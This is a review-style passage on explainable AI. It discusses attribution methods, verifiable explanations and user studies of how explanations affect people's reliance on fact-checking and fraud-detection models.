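A network that relies on a hospital's tag can still make correct diagnoses. Suppose it predicts pneumonia whenever it finds the tag. If 80 of 100 patients with the tag have pneumonia, the network is right about 80 of them. If the hospital later moves the scanner to a ward where only 10 of 100 patients have pneumonia, the network is right about 10. The heat maps would mark the tag in both wards. To foresee the drop in accuracy, a person has to know why the tag used to go with pneumonia and that this reason no longer applies.

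*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives a similar example. An image classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron, and the paper's method produced the explanation "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background probably misled the classifier. But the method could give the same explanation for a correctly labelled heron in a marsh. The researchers already knew that the label was wrong and used the explanation to understand why.

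A prediction can be wrong even when the attribution marks something relevant. Clark and colleagues note that people commonly assume a strongly marked feature is informative about the true label. Even when it is, the model can predict the wrong label from it. In the example with two diagnoses, the heat map marked exactly the right patch, but the network classified a tumour as pneumonia. A radiologist who looks at the patch again may catch the mistake, but the evidence against the diagnosis then comes from the X-ray and the radiologist's training.

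If an attribution gives no credit to a fact that the answer requires, the model may have guessed, or the attribution method may have missed an indirect influence. In a maths problem from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, a method that ignored influences between the model's own written steps failed to credit two sentences in the prompt that were needed for the answer. CAGE, a method that follows those influences, credited both.

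### Steps that a reader can check

A reader can check whether each step of a procedural explanation follows from the last, but can't do this with an attribution. In one of Ye and Durrett's examples, the question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model's explanation correctly gives Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Johnson's as 1808, but then concludes that Atzerodt was older. A reader can see the mistake and work out the right answer without knowing anything about the model.

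If an account of the steps is faithful, a bad step also suggests that other answers may be wrong. Suppose a program simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. It gets 1/4, which happens to be right. The same procedure turns 36/62 into 3/2, which can't be right because 36/62 is less than 1. A bad step removes the support for an answer but doesn't show that the answer is false.

Faithfulness matters less when the explanation is a good derivation. Suppose a model classifies 8,633 as not prime and gives the factorization 89 × 97 as its explanation. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying. The classification is equally well supported whether the factors came from trying many divisors, from the training data or from a guess. However, the multiplication doesn't show whether the model will be right about the next number.

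Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof. They write the premises, the conclusion and every step in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. If the checker works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

A valid proof doesn't show that its premises are true. If it starts from a wrong release date in the album text, it can still reach a false conclusion. A person also has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A proof that a model never gives women lower scores than men with the same recorded data doesn't show that those data are fair to women.

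### What fact-checkers want to see

Most claims about public life don't have formal proofs, so fact-checkers rely on sources and on steps that other people can repeat. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they reach verdicts and what they want from automated tools.

All ten talked about giving readers links to the sources, data and tools they had used. One described spelling out every step, including which page of a database to look at. Some chose free tools over paid ones so that readers could run the same check. They also preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, to news reports about them. Warren and colleagues point out that automated systems often use Wikipedia or news articles instead. If a newspaper misquoted someone, a system relying on that article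 could produce a false verdict even if its reasoning contained no errors.

Several of the fact-checkers found bare confidence scores unhelpful. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said a figure of 70% alone would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted. But a fact-checker in India said a high score from a tool for detecting AI-generated material made him more confident when he already suspected that something was fake. Such scores can be informative on average, as the calibration studies show, but they don't give a fact-checker anything to look up.

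The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation has to match the tool's inner workings. Three wanted clues they could understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool had worked differently. Others worried that the explanation could differ greatly from the tool's real process, and one feared that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

Each view seems right about a different kind of step. If an explanation cites a figure on page 43 of an official report, a fact-checker can check the figure in the report, and it doesn't matter how the tool found the page. If the explanation is that the tool searched a politician's posts from the past year and found no such remark, the verdict depends on whether the tool ran that search. The fact-checker could repeat the search, but then the tool would have saved them no work.

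Fact-checkers' articles aren't complete records of how they reached their verdicts either. In interviews, fact-checkers described their research as chaotic and said they arrange the published explanation in a logical order. At one organisation, the team keeps working on an article until its summary leads from the arguments to the verdict. Such an article gives readers grounds for accepting the verdict without recounting every dead end in the research.

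With only ten interviews, the study can't show how common these views are. It also records what fact-checkers say they want, which may differ from what helps them make accurate decisions.

### Scores for pieces of evidence

Attributions can help with part of this work by showing which documents affected a system's verdict. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) used LIME and SHAP to score whole pieces of evidence, such as a sentence or a table cell. They removed only evidence and kept the claim fixed. The starting value, which they call the intercept, covers the part of the output that they couldn't assign to any piece of evidence.

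In the invented album example, the two sentences' Shapley values of 0.285 and 0.335 and the intercept of 0.30 add up to the output of 0.92. These numbers would be the same if the text were wrong and the album had really come out in 1998, because the procedure uses only the claim, the evidence, the fact-checking model and the explanation method.

Bussotti and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate evidence that people had labelled useful from material they had labelled irrelevant. They used 100 training claims to choose the score above which a piece of evidence counted as useful. LIME and SHAP did better than one fact-checking model's built-in explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons. In general, useful evidence was harder to identify than irrelevant material. Success at this task shows that the scores tend to be higher for evidence that people consider relevant, but a model can rely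 on a relevant sentence and still misinterpret it.

The scores showed more about how the models tended to behave. When one small language model labelled claims from a Wikipedia-based dataset as refuted, most of the credit went to useful evidence. When it labelled them as supported, the typical contribution from evidence was close to zero, and only the intercept clearly stood out. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model may answer "supported" when it finds nothing to refute the claim. This pattern would give a fact-checker good reason not to rely on the model's "supported" verdicts, though many of those claims could be true.

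On a set of real-world claims, the same model's intercept was dominant for every label, and its verdicts had mediocre accuracy. That fits the idea that ignoring evidence leads to mistakes, but the result comes from one model on one dataset. The intercept also includes the model's default tendencies, so a large intercept doesn't prove that the model judged the claim from its wording.

Evidence scores are least helpful when the evidence is incomplete. In the Wikipedia-based dataset, the automatic search found only 36% of the evidence that people had marked as necessary, and just 7% of what it returned was relevant. LIME and SHAP score only the pieces that the search returned, so their scores won't reveal that a missing document refutes the claim. When the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed can't find the information they need, they contact officials or academics who might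 have it.

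## How people judge predictions when they see explanations

An explanation can't show that a prediction is correct, but people who see explanations might still get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. To test this, researchers give some people a model's predictions with explanations and others the predictions alone, then compare the two groups' decisions.

### What to measure

Suppose people judge whether 100 claims are true or false and get 65 right on their own, while a model gets 80 right. If people who see the model's answers get 76 right, the model has helped them, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone, so detecting it requires scores for the person alone, the model alone, and the two together.

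The combined score also doesn't distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, from underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Suppose people accept 75% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 80%. Because each claim is either true or false, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the claim right. The table shows the share of claims that people judge correctly.

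| | Model right on 80% of claims | Model right on 50% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 62.5% |
| With explanations | 76% | 55% |
| Accepting every answer | 80% | 50% |

These explanations make people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The gap between how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones shrinks from 25 points to 10. People's accuracy still rises with the better model, because they agree more often with a model that is usually right. How often people agree with a model therefore doesn't measure how much the explanations help them, and a study that shows people only correct predictions can't detect the harm.

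Researchers also have to measure confidence separately from accuracy. If people judge 70 claims correctly with or without explanations, but feel sure about 80 claims with explanations and 60 without, the explanations have only made them less likely to look for their mistakes.

### Experiments with highlights and attributions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the model alone was more accurate than the people. They instead used models about as accurate as their participants, on product reviews and questions from the US law school admission test. People working with a model were more accurate than either alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

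Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, showed 180 people 12 political headlines, half of them false, with an automated fact-checker's verdict on each. Thirty people saw only the verdicts. Five other groups of 30 also saw a mock-up explanation, which was a display in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention weights, a set of social media comments, or excerpts from news articles.

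Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from false to true. Lim and Perrault converted the ratings into agreement scores, where 4 means the person firmly gave the right verdict. Only SHAP raised the average score significantly, from 3.24 without an explanation to 3.49. No explanation significantly changed how willing people were to share the headlines.

The attention display scored only 3.21, even though Lim and Perrault gave it the same word scores as the SHAP display. They suggest the SHAP display was more convincing because it showed which words counted for and against the headline, while the attention display used a single colour. If so, how the software drew the scores mattered as well as the scores themselves.

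Lim and Perrault measured agreement against the true verdict, so agreeing with the fact-checker in their study meant being right. SHAP might have made people just as willing to accept a wrong verdict. People who saw LIME or SHAP explanations also gave more uniform ratings. The researchers count this as a benefit, but ratings would also be uniform if everyone accepted the same wrong verdict.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who use Shapley values at work. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. They saw a model's risk score for each case and, in most reviews, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then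 decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation. A clarity ratio of 1 means participants found the explanation about as clear as the average one.

| How the method fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
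| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from the whole dataset (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| The same, but drawing each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
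| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

If people would otherwise feel strongly confident in half of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that share to 61%. Three value functions clearly increased confidence, but none had a reliable effect on accuracy. The interventional version made little difference, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing the rise in confidence as consistent.

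The accuracy results are also compatible with moderate benefits or harms. For the zero baseline, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right about 80% of cases without explanations, they could have been right about 74% to 86% of cases with them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They infer this without reporting how often people accepted wrong scores. People were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have relied on the model's wrong scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

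Explanations that scored better on deletion and insertion tests, the usual tests of attributions, weren't clearer to participants and didn't make them more confident. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

### Experiments with written explanations and evidence

Written explanations can be more persuasive than a bar chart because they make an argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers use either search results or a language model's explanations to judge whether claims were true. People who read the explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced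 this overreliance, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than the search group.

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, tested explanations of news ratings on 406 crowdworkers and journalists. One group of 133 saw only an AI system's rating of how truthful each article was. Another group of 140 also saw a readability score and highlights of emotional language and of claims worth checking. A third group of 133 instead saw explanations written by people using material from the fact-checking site Snopes, which made them close to ideal explanations.

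Both kinds of explanation made the system seem more useful and easier to understand, and the two did not differ significantly. Crowdworkers and journalists both had higher median accuracy with written explanations, but their scores also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy, so it is unclear whether even the written explanations made people more accurate.

They also warn that explanations can lead to overconfidence and overreliance, but don't report measuring either. They have stronger evidence about what people want. Among participants who saw no explanations, 20.3% asked how the system had reached its ratings, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw written explanations. When asked how they judge an article's reliability, people mostly mentioned the reputation of its source, as the professional fact-checkers did in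 interviews.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on right and wrong predictions separately. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its percentage certainty. The model was right on half of the claims. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

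One group saw an explanation of the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the certainty. The last column of the table combines the two kinds of good decision, which are using right predictions and asking for more research on wrong ones.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Good decisions |
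|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the type of explanation didn't affect people's confidence either. People in all three groups made good decisions more than half the time, which is better than they would have done by accepting every prediction, so they could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent. But they still used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

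Unusually many participants read the evidence, with 64% opening both documents for every claim and only three people never opening any. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that more people opened the documents because they were on the same screen, though people may also take a fact-checking task more seriously than ordinary questions.

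The researchers conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the predictions. Participants named evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without it.

### Why people accept wrong predictions

People may assume that a system is competent because it provides explanations, without examining them. Lim and Perrault cite a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which even irrelevant details made people follow a model's predictions more often. The fraud analysts and their fellow participants may have reacted similarly, since the last explanation in the table of Shapley values seems to have raised their confidence slightly even though they found it more confusing than average.

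The fact-checking experiment with 208 people doesn't fit this explanation well. People who saw several paragraphs of reasons were no more confident than those who saw one sentence, and they weren't significantly more likely to use a wrong prediction. The effect may be weaker when people can compare the reasons with the evidence. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. These correlations were small, and they don't show whether trust made people skip the evidence or reading the evidence lowered their trust.

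Another cause is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. For example, the argument "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. Similarly, people may accept a bad explanation for a model's prediction if they already believe the prediction, and reject a good one if they don't.

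González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how prior beliefs affect experiments on explanations. They asked 123 people to predict a model's answers to questions about short passages, whether or not those answers were correct. One of the two models usually answered well. The other always chose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. For the question "When was the Latin version of the word Norman first recorded?", it would answer "recorded".

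Without explanations, people matched the silly model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. They saw the model's real answer after every question, but still didn't work out the rule. When the researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest attributions, people did much better:

| | No highlights | Integrated Gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
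| Silly model | 16% | 58% | 69% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would have concluded that Integrated Gradients was the better method. With the silly model, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, plain gradients did better. González and colleagues therefore recommend also testing models that behave in ways people don't expect. People may also have read the answers directly from the highlights, so the improvement doesn't prove that they understood the rule.

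Beliefs also affect how people deal with conflicting explanations. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations based on a claim's wording, its social context (such as who had shared it), or both. When the two explanations agreed, people were better at detecting misinformation. When the explanations conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some took the conflict as a reason to keep their existing beliefs, while others examined the explanations more closely and looked for more evidence.

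Checking a prediction also takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against what they would gain. Skipping a long explanation may be sensible if the model is usually right and a mistake would do little harm.

Explanations can also lead people to read less of the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw one of the uncertainty. The people with explanations made about as good decisions as those without. Reading less would be a benefit if it saved them time, but it could be dangerous if an explanation misquoted the evidence.

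### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the prediction. They think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, and that this is why explanations so rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

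For some problems, people can easily tell when an explanation is wrong. Finding the exit of a maze may take several minutes, but if someone draws a route, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking proposed factors of 8,633 is just as easy, since you only have to multiply them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test when explanations reduce overreliance. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and the researchers varied how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it. This study is the strongest support for the thesis because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took.

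The fraud-review results fit the thesis too. "Age value of 70 is high" may be an accurate reason for a model's score, but it doesn't help an analyst check whether a payment was fraudulent, so Fok and Weld would expect such explanations to leave accuracy unchanged.

The headline experiment is harder to interpret. The SHAP display raised people's scores, even though it contained only the headline's own words and so gave them nothing to check the headline against. The fact-checker's verdicts were right, so the display could have raised scores by persuading people to accept them. The news excerpts did give people something to check, but people who saw them agreed with the fact-checker more than the control group did on true headlines and less on false ones. This may be partly because Lim and Perrault always put an excerpt that supported the headline, or was neutral about it, at the top, even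 when the headline was false.

The experiment by Warren and colleagues includes an explanation that is easy to check. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict, "false", quoted a document saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much in three years or less. A reader could find the sentence in the document. This explanation probably added little, because people who didn't see it could read the same document.

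The explanation of the model's uncertainty about the windmill claim was much harder to use. It listed a headline, which denied that a professor had made the claim, as a reason for more certainty, but listed some of the words in that headline as a reason for less. One participant in this group complained that some of the explanations were "very contradictory".

The results on links to sources are a problem for the thesis. Warren and colleagues report that when Kim and colleagues added sources to a language model's answers, people relied less on wrong answers, even though they seldom clicked on the links. They can't have verified much by following the links. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility explains the result, since Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct information. Links to unreliable sites might have had the opposite effect.

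Designers can also reduce overreliance without changing the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues did so with designs that made people think before relying on the AI system, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is another reason not to treat perceived usefulness as a measure of benefit.

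The thesis seems right about single decisions, but no result can count against it if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after finding that it helped. A fair test would first measure how long people take to check answers with and without each explanation, and then see whether the explanations that save the most time also reduce overreliance the most. The thesis also has little bearing on people who use explanations to learn about a model in general, such as those who noticed that a classifier relied on snow.

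### Why the studies disagree

Si and colleagues found that wrong explanations misled people, while Warren and colleagues found no significant increase in overreliance. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' later study quoted specific parts of the evidence, which people could open with one click. People who read only a model's explanation of a claim have to trust its facts.

The choices were also different. Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In a pilot, people concentrated on reading the evidence and largely ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the prediction or do more research. Asking for more research is a safe way to express doubt that people don't have when they must answer "true" or "false". With the new question, the study measured how well people chose when to rely on the model, not how many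 claims they would have judged correctly.

The model's accuracy affects the results even if people behave the same way. In the invented example at the start, the same explanations helped people when the model was right 80% of the time and harmed them when it was right half the time. Models have improved greatly since most of these experiments. If people now see fewer wrong predictions, agreeing more often will raise their average accuracy, but they may also become less likely to notice the remaining mistakes.

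Most participants were crowdworkers judging claims that had no consequences for them. Experts know more and have more at stake, so they might check explanations more carefully, but we can't tell from these studies whether they do. Schmitt and colleagues don't say how many of their participants were journalists. In the fraud study, the professional analysts were about as accurate as everyone else, with an odds ratio of 0.94, but there were only five of them, and only some of the cases were about fraud.
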